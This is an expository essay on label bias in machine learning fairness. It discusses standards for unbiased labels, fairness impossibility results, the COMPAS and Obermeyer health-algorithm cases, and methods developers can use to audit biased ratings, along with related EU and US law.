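If the file is supposed to describe ability, the $40,000 income is the wrong measure. Income depends on hours, local wages and what an industry can afford, so a brilliant nurse who works two days a week may earn less than a mediocre one who works five. An unbiased file would replace income with a score for how well each person can do a job. The census interviewers didn't measure that, so somebody would have to.

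Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, explain why this gap is so hard to close. They call the target qualities the "construct space" and the records the "observed space". A decision process is fair, in their terms, if people who are close together in the construct space get similar decisions:

**if distance(x, y) ≤ ε, then distance(decision for x, decision for y) ≤ ε′**

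Here *ε* and *ε*′ are small tolerances. Nobody can check this directly, because the distances between people's real qualities can't be observed, so a developer has to make an assumption about them. Friedler and colleagues describe two common ones. "What you see is what you get" means that the record preserves the real distances between people to within a small error. "We're all equal" means that the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, so any large gap between them in the record comes from the measurement.

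The two assumptions call for opposite treatment of the same records. Suppose men's recorded incomes average $10,000 more than women's. If what you see is what you get, people with similar incomes have similar skill, so a program that raises women's scores to match men's is unfair to the men, whereas leaving the scores alone is unfair to the women if both groups are equally skilled. Friedler and colleagues prove that each treatment achieves its aim under the matching assumption and show that it can fail under the other.

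Skill and bias may also each explain part of the gap. If skill accounted for $4,000 of the $10,000 and bias for the rest, keeping the record would leave women's salaries $6,000 too low, and equalising the averages would make them $4,000 too high. Friedler and colleagues allow for such mixtures, but a developer would need to know how much of the gap came from bias to correct the record.

The timing of the measurement also matters. Friedler and colleagues describe one college that wants applicants who are accomplished now, and another that wants those with the most potential at birth. Suppose a girl's teachers steered her away from mathematics and she never learned to program. An accurate programming test at 30 would give her a low score, which would be an unbiased measure of what she can do but a poor measure of what she could have done.

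Even perfect skill scores would be a problem if the file reduced them to "yes" and "no". Friedler and colleagues prove that when people vary continuously, any rule that sorts them into separate categories must give different results to some pair of nearly identical people. The Adult dataset, for example, puts someone who earned $49,900 and someone who earned $50,100 in different categories.

### What they would have been paid without discrimination

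Many people would probably say that an unbiased salary file should show what everyone would have earned if nobody had discriminated. Those salaries are hard to estimate because someone has to decide how much else in the world would also have been different.

Suppose men in the imaginary woman's occupation earn $44,000 for the same hours, and men of her age and education average $52,000 across all occupations.

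| What the correction assumes | Her income | Above $50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No discrimination against her | $40,000 | No |
| Lower pay for women in the same occupation | $44,000 | No |
| Barriers to better-paid occupations as well | $52,000 | Yes |

Choosing between the last two rows means deciding whether to adjust for occupation, the same problem job levels posed at Google. The $44,000 figure is better if she chose her occupation freely, but too low if employers in better-paid fields turned her away. Adult records her occupation but not how she came to have it.

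Both corrections also assume that men's pay would stay the same. If employers had never discriminated, more women would have competed for the best-paid jobs, which might have lowered pay for those jobs. Without the money they saved by underpaying women, employers might also have paid everyone a little less or hired fewer people. So men's incomes in the file might need changing too, and no survey of 1994 as it actually was could show by how much.

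Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* They doubt that it makes sense to imagine the same person with a different sex and everything else unchanged. Their main example is a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared within departments, because women applied more often to those that were hard to get into.

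The computer scientist Judea Pearl draws this case as a diagram with arrows from sex to admission, from sex to choice of department, and from department to admission. He treats the first arrow as discrimination. To isolate the discrimination, an analyst imagines fixing everybody's department and switching only the sex on the application form. This works only if each arrow represents a separate mechanism, so that changing one leaves the others unchanged. In Pearl's method, this property is called modularity.

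Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex is not modular in this way. "Math is a male-y thing", they write. The expectation that men do mathematics and women do not is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, not a separate effect of having a certain body. They compare it to Catholicism. An individual Catholic may reject the Pope's authority, but if the whole church dropped the papacy, "Catholic" would mean something else. Likewise, if as many women as men chose mathematics, "woman" would mean something else, so an analyst who imagines that world can't assume that admissions officers would react to the word as they do now.

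They support this with the example of attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejected applicants with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but this would not be the same kind of wrong as sex discrimination, because earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and into the humanities, rejecting them would become that kind of wrong. An analyst isolating the "direct" effect of sex therefore holds fixed a social pattern that is part of what makes the effect objectionable.

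*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that counterfactuals about race might require an incoherent theory of what race is.

If this argument is right, there may be no fact about what the woman in the file would have earned as a man.

This objection is weaker against the narrower question of how a particular employer would have responded to the same application with a man's name on it. Joe Collier answered a question of this kind at St George's by changing two entries on a form. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one can make such changes for an individual, but they object to treating the result as the effect of sex alone, because the employer reacts to everything a woman's name suggests.

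Their own proposal would not produce an unbiased dollar figure for anyone in Adult either. They want researchers to diagram the social practices that make up a category such as sex, and then argue about which ways of acting on those practices are wrong. That could help a court or a company decide what counts as discrimination.

### Equal distributions across groups

The remaining standard avoids these questions by requiring incomes to have the same distribution in every group. One way to achieve this is to find each woman's percentile among women and each man's among men, then give each person the income at that percentile in the whole population. If the woman with $40,000 earns more than 80% of women, she would get the income at the 80th percentile overall. That is above $50,000, so her label would change to "yes".

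Of every 1,000 women, about 110 have a "yes" in the original data and about 240 would have one in the new file, so about 130 labels would change. Some men's labels would have to change to "no" to keep the overall share at 24%.

This correction needs only each person's group and rank. But it assumes that the groups are equal in whatever the records are meant to describe and that the ranking within each group is right. If employers underpaid mothers but not other women, mothers would still rank too low among women after the correction.

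Friedler and colleagues point out that one can adopt this standard without believing that the groups are equal. A college might treat them as equal because it thinks applicants should not suffer for differences caused by circumstances they couldn't control. Data could not refute that decision about what people are owed. But the file would no longer be evidence of what anyone earned or could do, and a lender who used it would overestimate what many of the 130 women could repay.

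Equal distributions across groups also do not guarantee equality across their subgroups. A file could have equal numbers of white men, white women, Black men and Black women, with high incomes for 10% of the white men and Black women and 38% of the white women and Black men. The share with high incomes would be 24% for men, women, white people and Black people, yet white women would be almost four times as likely as Black women to have a high income.

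### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

People who agree on the right label can still disagree about whether a model trained on it treats groups equally. Suppose an employer uses a model to select applicants, and 30% of Group A and 10% of Group B are qualified. In both groups, the model selects 70% of the qualified applicants (its detection rate), and 70% of the applicants it selects are qualified (its precision).

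| Out of 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 300 | 100 |
| Selected and qualified | 210 | 70 |
| Selected but unqualified | 90 | 30 |
| All unqualified applicants | 700 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 12.9% | 3.3% |

The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants whom the model selects. An unqualified applicant from Group A is almost four times as likely to be selected as one from Group B, although the model is equally precise in both groups and equally good at finding qualified applicants.

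No cleverer model could avoid this while keeping the other two figures equal at 70%. Chouldechova (2017) shows in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that the rates obey a fixed equation. If *p* is the share of a group that qualifies, then

**false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × detection rate**

Group A's false positive rate is 0.3/0.7 × 0.3/0.7 × 0.7, or 12.9%. For Group B, the first fraction becomes 0.1/0.9, which gives 3.3%. Raising Group B's false positive rate to 12.9% without changing its detection rate would mean selecting about 116 unqualified people instead of 30, and precision would fall from 70% to about 38%.

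Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. COMPAS's maker replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right about the numbers. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. According to the equation, if precision and detection rates were equal for both groups, this difference alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

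*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes a similar theorem for models that give a probability instead of a yes or no. The conflict between ideas of fairness disappears only if the model predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of positive cases. The theorem applies equally to human judges, so replacing a model with a panel of people would not remove the conflict.

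Using a different threshold for each group moves the inequality from error rates to precision. In a worked example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), 50% of one group and 30% of the other are positive cases. With a single threshold, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the threshold for the second group makes its error rates nearly equal to the first group's but reduces its precision from 68.5% to about 54%.

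Some philosophers and statisticians think that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) gives the example of predicting who is tall. A well-calibrated tool will have a higher false positive rate for men because more men are tall, but a given score indicates the same chance of being tall for a man as for a woman. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) adds that a developer can sometimes lower a group's false positive rate by making the predictions worse, which helps nobody. These are good reasons not to treat the rate as a complete test of fairness. The height example applies less well to salaries or arrests, though, because prejudice can affect those records but did not cause the difference in height between men and women.

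The standard chosen for the label affects this conflict. In a faithful record of pay, different shares of men and women earn above $50,000, so the measures conflict. The equal-distributions standard makes the shares equal and removes the conflict, but only because whoever made the file has already settled the disagreement by changing the labels.

*Fairness On The Ground*, by Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues at Facebook (2021), points out that all of these rates also treat the labels as true. Suppose that 300 people in Group B are qualified, but past managers recognised only 100 of them. A perfect model would select all 300. Measured against the managers' labels, its precision would be 33% and its false positive rate 22%, so it would seem to select far too many people from Group B.

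### Adding bias to a file and taking it out

Isley and colleagues studied wrong labels by treating admissions scores as correct and then adding a known bias to them. Other researchers have done the same to test whether a method can recover the original labels or produce a model that does well on them.

*How to be fair?* (2024) describes an experiment by Wick and colleagues (2019), who tested the common belief that making a model fairer makes it less accurate. They added growing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset, and concluded that the trade-off is largely an illusion created by biased labels. The managers above show how this can happen. A model that copies their labels for Group B is 100% accurate by those labels, but it gets the true status of 200 of the 1,000 people wrong. A perfect model is 80% accurate by the managers' labels. Testing on the biased labels therefore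 makes the perfect model look 20 points less accurate than the copy, when it is actually 20 points more accurate.

When Wick and colleagues added selection bias, every fairness method they tried performed worse, except one that could also learn from unlabelled data.

Blum and Stangl (2020) studied labels that wrongly mark some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. They showed that requiring equal detection rates can make a model trained on such labels more accurate, according to Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) in *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*. Liao and Naghizadeh then examined which fairness requirements still work when labels have this error.

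An example shows why the answer depends on the requirement. In a group of 1,000 people, 300 are qualified, but a past decision-maker recognised only a random 200 of them. A model selects 210 of the 300 qualified people and 90 of the 700 others.

| Measure | With true labels | With biased labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group selected | 30% | 30% |
| Detection rate | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 12.9% | 20% |

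The share selected doesn't depend on the labels. The detection rate also stays the same, because the 200 people recognised as qualified are a random sample of the 300 who are, so the model selects 70% of them too. But the 100 unrecognised people now count as unqualified, and the model selects 70 of them, which brings the apparent false positives to 160 among the 800 people labelled unqualified. A developer who required equal false positive rates would then make it harder for this group to be selected, adding to the original bias.

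The detection rate remains reliable only if the errors are random among qualified people. The Finnish teachers who marked immigrants down did so mainly to the strongest students. With errors like those, the people still labelled as qualified would not be a representative sample of all qualified people. Liao and Naghizadeh also found that other kinds of error, such as mistakes in applicants' recorded test scores, leave different requirements intact. A developer therefore needs to know what kind of bias is in the data before choosing a method to resist it.

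These experiments need a clean starting file because researchers measure a method's success by comparing its results with the truth. Liao and Naghizadeh used Adult as one of their test files. Suppose a researcher wrongly relabels a fifth of the high-income women in it, which lowers the share of women above $50,000 from 11% to about 9%. A method then restores every label, and the share returns to 11%. This proves that the method can undo that change, but not that an unbiased file would show 11%. If discrimination had already lowered the share from 15% to 11% before the survey, the method could score perfectly in the experiment without correcting that.

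Artificial data avoid this problem. *Where to Intervene?* also uses a program that generates imaginary people with a chosen amount of label bias, so their correct labels are known. But the program's designers chose how qualification relates to group membership, and a method that works on their invented population may fail on a real one if real employers made different mistakes from the simulated ones.

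### The standards used in the earlier cases

In the cases described so far, researchers, courts and companies used different standards, often without stating them. The table gives the main comparison in each case.

| Record | Who judged | Reference | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aileen Rizo's salary | Her previous employer and the officials who set the pay schedule | Pay of men in the same job | Equal pay for the same work |
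| Interview scores at St George's | The selection panel, then a program based on its decisions | The same form with sex and ethnicity changed | Same form, same score |
| Finnish exam marks | The student's teacher | A second marker who saw no name but saw the teacher's mark | Same answers, same mark |
| Israeli exam marks | The student's teacher | A separate exam marked without names | Same gap between boys and girls on both exams |
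| TOEFL essay scores | A language model trained on human scores | Broad score bands from human raters | Same score for essays of equal quality |
| Google salaries | Managers and recruiters | Colleagues with the same job, level, location and rating | Equal pay within those groups |
| Harvard's personal ratings | Admissions officers | Other parts of the application and alumni interviewers' ratings | Same rating for similar applicants |
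| Salary advice | Language models | The same request with a different gender cue | Same advice for the same qualifications |
| Uber drivers' earnings | Nobody, once Uber had set the formula | Trip records and the formula | Same pay for the same trip |
| Pulse oximeter readings | Nobody, once the maker had calibrated the device | Oxygen in arterial blood | The true oxygen level |
| Radioactive decay counts | Nobody | A known correction for missed decays | The true number of decays |

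Whenever a person or a language model judged people, the studies compared that judgement with another judgement, with the treatment of comparable people, or with the result for the same case with a different cue. Most of these comparisons test whether similar people got similar results, which is closest to the narrow version of pay without discrimination.

A different standard could have reversed some of the findings. Uber's earnings meet a standard of equal pay for the same trip, but not one that requires groups to have the same distribution of earnings. At Harvard, Asian Americans would have had no grounds for complaint under a standard of equal admission rates, because the penalty that the two economists argued about appeared only among applicants with similar academic records.

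## What developers can do without a bias-free reference

Developers often have to decide what to do with human judgements before anyone has agreed what standard they should meet. Suppose a company wants a model to choose employees for a leadership course. Its managers have rated everyone's performance, and they called 50% of men and 40% of women high performers. Nobody knows how much of that 10-point gap comes from the employees' performance and how much from the managers' judgement, and no independent test can settle it. The developer can still learn a good deal, but it makes sense to check first whether the ratings describe what the company wants, because a bigger sample or a more sophisticated model won't help if they don't.

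### Stating the use and the target quality

The developer should start by writing down what the model is for and which quality its label should capture. Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, call a systematic difference between the label and that quality "target variable bias" and cite a case in which it contributed to unwarranted firings of teachers. In the invented company, the ratings describe how well people did last year's job, but the course is for people who would be good at managing others, so even a completely fair rating could be a poor label.

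The company also has to pick a standard. Of the four in the previous section, an accurate measure of skill seems the natural choice for a course like this, though a company that thinks it has held women back for years might prefer an estimate of where they would be if it hadn't.

At Facebook, Bakalar and colleagues separated questions about the product, the policy and its implementation. Whether it is right to train only a few people is a question about the product. Whether part-time staff can count as high performers is a question about policy, and whether managers apply the rules equally well to men and women is a question about implementation. Separating these questions makes it clear who has to act. If the rules exclude part-timers and most part-timers are women, an engineer can't fix that by retraining the model, and testing the managers' accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

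### Tracing who made the decisions

The developer then needs to know who gave the ratings, what instructions they had, what they knew about the employee, and who left before the review. Sometimes this history explains a gap even though no manager was prejudiced. For example, if head office made every department give high ratings to the same share of its staff, some good people in strong departments would get low ratings. If women were more likely than men to work in those departments, their average rating would be lower.

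Li and colleagues found that developers can misidentify the disadvantaged group if they train a model and see whose ratings it predicts worst. Suppose managers gave low ratings to nearly all women who worked part time, but judged men on many things that the file doesn't record. A model would predict the women's ratings more accurately, so men would seem to be the disadvantaged group. Li and colleagues also found that comparing two models by the size of these gaps in accuracy can lead a developer to choose the more biased one.

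If several people have rated the same employees more than once, the 2026 measurement method of Chew and colleagues can help a company decide what to change. Errors that cluster on particular employees suggest that the question is ambiguous for people in those jobs, and the company can rewrite it. If errors cluster by rater, the company could train those raters or add a second rater. If the same rater contradicts an earlier rating for no visible reason, the cause may be tiredness or haste.

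The method also helps to show whether the raters share one idea of a good leader or each have their own. If they each have their own, a majority vote discards real disagreement, and Chew and colleagues suggest modelling the individual raters or the whole spread of answers. For example, the company could record that six out of ten raters called someone a high performer, instead of writing "yes". Chew and colleagues' equation has no term for social group, so the developer would also have to compare the errors for men and women.

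### A second record and a blind panel

A second record is useful if its flaws differ from those of the first. Colleagues' reviews may be a weak check on managers' ratings, because colleagues work in the same offices and may share the managers' opinion of women. Sales figures don't depend on opinion in that way, but they do depend on who got the best territories. If women sell as much as men in similar territories and still get lower ratings, the ratings look doubtful. If women also sell less, the developer learns less, because customers may treat men and women differently too.

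A stronger check is to have a panel re-rate a random sample of employees without knowing who they are. This has the same limits as blind marking in schools, and work is harder to anonymise than an exam paper. The panel might see written reports, project results and customers' comments, with names and pronouns taken out, but would miss what people did in meetings.

### How much bias would close the gap

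Before paying for a panel, the developer can calculate how much bias it would have to find. This is a sensitivity analysis. Let *f* be the share of strong women whom managers rated low. If managers rated no weak woman high, their 40% equals the true rate multiplied by 1 − *f*, so

**true rate for women = 0.40 / (1 − f)**

If *f* is 10%, the true rate is 44.4%. If *f* is 20%, the true rate is 50%, the same as the men's. Bias against strong women therefore explains the whole gap only if managers overlooked one in five of them.

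Suppose the panel re-rates 440 women and judges 200 of them strong. Managers had rated 176 of those 200 high and 24 low, so the estimate of *f* is 12%. Its standard error is √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or 2.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 7.5% to 16.5%.

| Strong women whom managers rated low | True rate for women | Gap to men's 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 10.0 points |
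| 7.5% (low end of the interval) | 43.2% | 6.8 points |
| 12% (the panel's estimate) | 45.5% | 4.5 points |
| 16.5% (high end of the interval) | 47.9% | 2.1 points |
| 20% | 50.0% | None |

The gap shrinks by about half but doesn't disappear, even at the high end of the interval.

That interval accounts only for chance in sampling. The calculation also assumes that the panel was right about everybody. If the panel missed 20 strong women whom the managers had also rated low, the sample contained 220 strong women and the managers had overlooked 44 of them, which is exactly 20%, so the gap disappears. A panel that shares the managers' blind spots could easily miss 20 people out of 440.

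The assumption that managers rated men correctly matters just as much. If one in eleven of the men's high ratings was undeserved, the men's true rate is also 45.5% and there is no gap. But if managers overlooked 12% of strong men as well, the men's true rate is 56.8% and the gap is about 11 points, slightly larger than the one in the file. So the panel should re-rate men too, even though the complaint concerns women.

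Finally, managers may have rated a share *g* of weak women high. The true rate would then be (0.40 − *g*) / (1 − *f* − *g*), or 42.2% if *f* is 12% and *g* is 5%.

The panel's verdicts on weak employees also help show what kind of mistake the managers make. To identify it, Bakalar and colleagues use signal detection theory, a method from psychology. In this theory, a rater forms an impression of each person, with some random error, and answers "high" if the impression passes a threshold. Managers could overlook strong women either because they set a higher threshold for women or because their impressions of women are less reliable. The figures below are invented.

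| Whom managers are rating | Strong employees rated high | Weak employees rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 84% | 16% |
| Women, with a higher threshold | 69% | 7% |
| Women, with less reliable impressions | 69% | 31% |

The managers recognise 69% of strong women in both cases, so only the last column distinguishes them. If *z* converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, the threshold is

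**−½ × [z(strong rated high) + z(weak rated high)]**

For men this is −½ × (1 − 1), or 0. For women in the second row it is −½ × (0.5 − 1.5), or 0.5, so managers should lower the bar for them by half a standard deviation. For women in the third row it is 0. There, the same change would raise the share of strong women rated high from 69% to 84%, but also the share of weak women rated high from 31% to 50%. Managers would do better to get to know women's work. Bakalar and colleagues point out that the method needs some source of truth about who is strong, which here means trusting the panel again.

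The analysis estimates how many labels are wrong but doesn't identify which ones. Of every 1,000 women, managers rated 600 low, and the panel's estimate implies that about 55 of those are strong. If the developer changed 55 of the 600 labels at random, only about one change in eleven would be right. It would be better to use the panel's ratings as a test set for comparing models trained in different ways on the managers' ratings.

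### Changing the label

The best-documented case of replacing a biased label comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial program that chose patients for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply programs of this type to about 200 million people a year. The program was meant to find patients with complex health needs, but its label was the cost of their care.

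The algorithm didn't use race as an input, and it predicted cost fairly. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, at the median score $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the score that put patients straight onto the list for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The health system spent $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor and that Black patients have less trust in the health system.

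Laboratory results and blood pressure readings provided a second record with different flaws. They showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than white patients with the same score.

The study's most quoted figures come from a simulation. Among patients whose scores put them straight onto the list, 17.7% were Black. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the share to 46.5%. Because the swaps used each patient's race and actual number of conditions, the increase measures the size of the problem, not what a new label would achieve.

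Obermeyer and colleagues tested new labels by training three models in the same way on the hospital's data. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
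| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label from cost to health nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The new model was better at finding sick patients but worse at finding expensive ones, so whether it was less accurate depends on which group the hospital wanted to find.

The program's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A label combining predicted health with predicted cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

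The new label is also flawed because it includes only diagnosed chronic conditions, and people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed ones. If that happens more often to Black patients, the figure of 7,758 understates the remaining bias.

The invented company could train its model on what happens after the course, such as what people's teams think of them as managers a year later. But if managers set a higher bar for women, the women who took the course may do better than the men, which is the bias reversal described in the section on St George's. Guerdan and colleagues add that a decision can change the outcome it is supposed to predict. The course may turn mediocre managers into good ones, and the file can't show what it would have done for the people who never went.

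### When more inputs make the model worse

A developer who must use a biased label can still choose the model's inputs. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that including every available input can be a mistake when the label differs systematically from the target quality. The usual advice is to include them all, because useful information improves the predictions and a model will ignore the rest.

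Their main example is a model that predicts arrests because nobody can observe offences. Take two people with two arrests each in the past year, one from a heavily policed neighbourhood and one from a lightly policed one. Suppose that people commit 6 offences a year on average, and that next year's number falls halfway between this year's and 6. (These numbers are invented.)

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
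|---|---|---|
| Arrests this year | 2 | 2 |
| Offences that lead to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Offences this year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses neighbourhood as an input correctly predicts more arrests for the person who lives in the heavily policed area. A judge who reads this prediction as a risk of offending will detain the wrong person. Without neighbourhood, the model gives both people the same score, which predicts arrests less accurately but offences more accurately.

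The general rule concerns people who are alike in the model's other inputs, *X*. Let *Y* be the target quality, *Y*′ the label and *Z* the additional input. The developer should leave out *Z* if

**cov(Y, Z | X) and cov(Y′, Z | X) have opposite signs**

In words, *Z* goes up with the label but down with the target quality, or the reverse. The rule assumes that the prediction changes in a straight line as *Z* changes. The reason is that adding *Z* gives different predictions to people who previously had the same one, which changes the average squared error by

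**variance of the new predictions − 2 × their covariance with Y**

again among people with the same *X*. The variance can't be negative, so if the covariance is zero or negative, spreading out the predictions only adds error. A small positive covariance may not be enough to pay for the variance either, so some harmful inputs will pass the test. If the label differs from the target quality only by independent random noise, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the usual advice is right.

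The same thing could happen with performance ratings. Suppose two employees both have an average rating, but one has a strict manager. That employee is probably the better of the two, but will probably get the lower rating next year. A model that predicts ratings partly from the manager's identity would rank them in the wrong order.

The file shows how *Z* relates to the label, but not to the target quality. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues demonstrated this with 25,918 felony arrests from one American county and offences they had to simulate. Leaving location out of the model improved it when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and arrest record, but made it worse when they assumed that such people were sufficiently more likely to do so.

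They could test the idea more directly on a synthetic version of Obermeyer's data, which included patients' later health. Two models were trained to predict future cost. One used 150 inputs covering health, past spending and demographic details, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the simpler model found more of the patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it also selected more Black patients.

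They advise getting the true label for a small group, if it is too expensive to get for everyone, and using that group to decide which inputs to keep. The 440 women from the panel and a similar sample of men could form this group. A developer can also use the group to compare fairness methods. This is safer than trusting a published ranking, because Simson and colleagues found in 2025 that no method consistently performed best.

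A newer approach is to give a model each application's scores on a readable rubric instead of its full text. Isley, Gaebler and Goel, who found in 2026 that application texts revealed gender almost perfectly, propose this method. The scores contain fewer clues to who wrote the application, but somebody has to choose what goes into the rubric.

### Comparing the model with the people it would replace

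People who build such models often object that critics hold the models to the wrong standard. If the company drops its model, the same managers who produced the ratings will make the choices, and their choices will be biased too. On this view, a biased model is still worth using if it is less biased than the managers.

This is a good argument against comparing a model with perfection. But it assumes that someone can measure which decision-maker is less biased, and the answer depends on the label. Obermeyer and colleagues had data on the patients whom doctors enrolled after seeing the program's scores, about 1.3% of the total. They compared these patients with those their own models would have enrolled.

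| Who chose the patients | Black patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, after seeing the program's scores | 19.2% | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| Model predicting cost | 17.2% | 10.0% | 4.7% |
| Model predicting health | 29.2% | 6.7% | 7.6% |

The cost model looks more than three times as good as the doctors when judged by cost, but only about 1.4 times as good when judged by illness, and it chose fewer Black patients than they did. The health model did better than the doctors in every column, which is evidence that a model can improve on people if it has a better label.

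Even that comparison may be unfair to the doctors. Guerdan and colleagues point out that people see things that aren't in the file and often aim at something broader than the label. A doctor may pass over a very sick patient whom the extra nurses couldn't help, and this counts as a failure in the table. Administrative rules also limited whom the doctors could enrol. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed experiments on people working with models and found that only a small fraction examined problems of this kind.

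The company could also give its managers a rubric or have a blind panel choose, instead of using a model. A model applies the same pattern to everybody, while a biased manager affects one team. If several employers buy the same model, someone it wrongly rejects at one firm will be assessed by it again at the next. I would be more persuaded by a model that beat the best human procedure the company could afford than by one that beat its current managers.

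### Limiting the use or not building

A developer who is still unsure can limit what the model is used for. It could flag employees whom managers rated low but whose records resemble those of high performers, and never remove anyone from the list. Its mistakes would then lead to some wasted interviews. The company could also use the model to find departments whose ratings should be reviewed, without scoring any individual.

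Having a person review each decision is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Doctors made the final decision on most enrolments in the health programme and could see each patient's records. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have given 26.9%.

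Sometimes the right decision is not to build the model. The case for stopping is strong if nobody can say what the target quality is, or if nobody can afford to check it even for a small sample. It is stronger still if a mistake would be hard to reverse, as when a medical school turns somebody away. The invented company could do without a model by running the course twice a year and admitting everyone who applies.

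### Documentation and monitoring

If the company goes ahead, it should document what it has learned, because the next developer will otherwise see only a column called "high performer". The usual formats are a datasheet, which describes how a dataset was made, and a model card, which describes what a model is for and how well it works for different groups. Here the datasheet should record who gave the ratings and why, the panel's 12% with its interval, and that a panel with the same blind spots as the managers could have hidden the rest of the gap. Bakalar and colleagues warn that such documents state a system's limits without resolving the policy questions behind them.

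The company also has to keep checking, partly because the model will affect its own future data. Managers will know who took the course and may rate those people higher afterwards, and if a model is trained on the new ratings, the earlier selections will seem to have been good ones. The company can guard against this by giving a few places by lottery to people who would not have been selected using the model, and seeing how they do. Bakalar and colleagues add that corrections can also cause harm as they accumulate, so somebody has to review those too.

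A small yearly check can't detect small changes. If the panel samples 200 strong women each year and finds 12% overlooked one year and 16% the next, the rise could be due to chance. It would have to be nearly 7 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. The developer can test how large a bias the check can detect by planting biases of known size in a copy of the data, as Vohra and Ravikiran did with their medical triage cases in 2026.

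### What the law asks

The European Union's AI Act sets the most direct legal requirements for training data. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that decide admissions, mark students, select job applicants or influence promotions. For these, Article 10 requires data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data should measure, look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The article therefore requires much of the work described above, though it doesn't require data to be free of bias.

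Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, defines a provider as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it to use under their own name. A deployer is anyone who uses one. The invented company would be both. The Act exempts research done before a system goes on the market.

These duties have not started yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It cites delays to technical standards and to the national authorities that will enforce the rules. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus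 on AI* (2026). A system on the market before the date that applies to it is exempt as long as its design doesn't change, so some models trained on old ratings may remain exempt for years.

The same amendment makes it easier to look for bias. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. They must also restrict access, record their reasons, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. The company would need this permission to compare ethnic groups, but not to compare men and women, because sex is not one of the sensitive categories. The deletion rule may make monitoring harder, since a company that has deleted the data would have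 to collect them again to repeat the check a year later. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027.

In December 2026, by contrast, the US Education Department withdrew the Biden administration's guidance on AI bias in schools, as *Trump Administration Scraps Biden-Era Guidance on AI Bias in Schools* (Klein, 2026) reports. The guidance was one of 118 documents that the department withdrew together. *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (Modan, 2026) quotes the department's description of them as "outdated, inconsistent, or unnecessary" and its aim of ending "federal micromanagement". Another of the documents had explained that civil rights law allowed schools to investigate racial disparities.

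Guidance only explains the law, so withdrawing it doesn't make discrimination legal. A change in July 2026 may matter more. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department now treats a school policy that disproportionately harms one group of students as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. A model that learned from old grades to mark one group's essays too low would usually not count as discriminatory under this standard, because nobody intended it.
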